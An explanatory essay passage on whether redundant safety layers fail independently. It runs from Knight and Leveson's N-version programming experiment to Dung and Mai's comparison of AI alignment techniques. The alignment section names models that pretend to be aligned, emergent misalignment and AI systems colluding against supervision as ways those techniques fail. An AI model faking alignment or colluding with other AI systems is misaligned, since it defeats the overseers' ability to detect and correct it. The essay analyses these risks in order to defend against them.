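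The programs were reliable, as six never failed and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. Working from the experiment's counts, one can calculate how often at least two of three randomly chosen versions fail on the same input:

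| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | About 700 |
| Three versions with a majority vote | About 37 |
| The same three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

The vote made the system about 19 times as reliable, but multiplying the separate failure rates would have given an improvement of more than 600 times. Extra layers can be worth having even when a safety case badly overstates their value by assuming that they fail independently.

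In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) looked for the causes of the shared failures. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, presumably because parts of the problem were harder than others. More surprisingly, different mistakes in different parts of the programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult however the programmer approached them. The experiment used students and only one problem, so the factor of 19 may not apply elsewhere, but the results do disprove the idea that separate teams guarantee independent failures.

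Language models have revived interest in the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment now that models write programs cheaply. However, several programs written by one model may be even less independent than 27 written by different students, because the model's programs all come from the same training.

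Dung and Mai ask a similar question about methods for aligning AI. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and easy to add to current models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

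- abilities that grow very far or very suddenly
- models that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training
- tasks that are no easier to judge than to perform
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over safely to new situations

The two techniques that rely on other AI systems could also fail if those systems collude. Adding the second and third techniques to the first may therefore provide much less protection than it seems to.

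Dung and Mai see more promise in a pair of techniques with different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive one. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Unlike debate, it wouldn't be vulnerable to collusion or to tasks that are hard to judge. The only condition that would defeat both techniques is the failure of good behaviour to carry over. But if debate turned out to be too expensive, adding a cheap second technique wouldn't solve that problem.

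These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their summary contradicts their text on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures, but the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai identify don't show how often two techniques would fail together. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and controls on deployment, so it provides little evidence about the outside checks that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

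Outside checks can share a weakness with the system they guard even when they share no code. The file-clearing agent chooses files by the date they were last opened, and the manager sees the same date in her report. If that date is misleading, both are likely to decide that nobody needs the file. The holding area doesn't use the date, so it keeps the file for another 30 days even if both are wrong.
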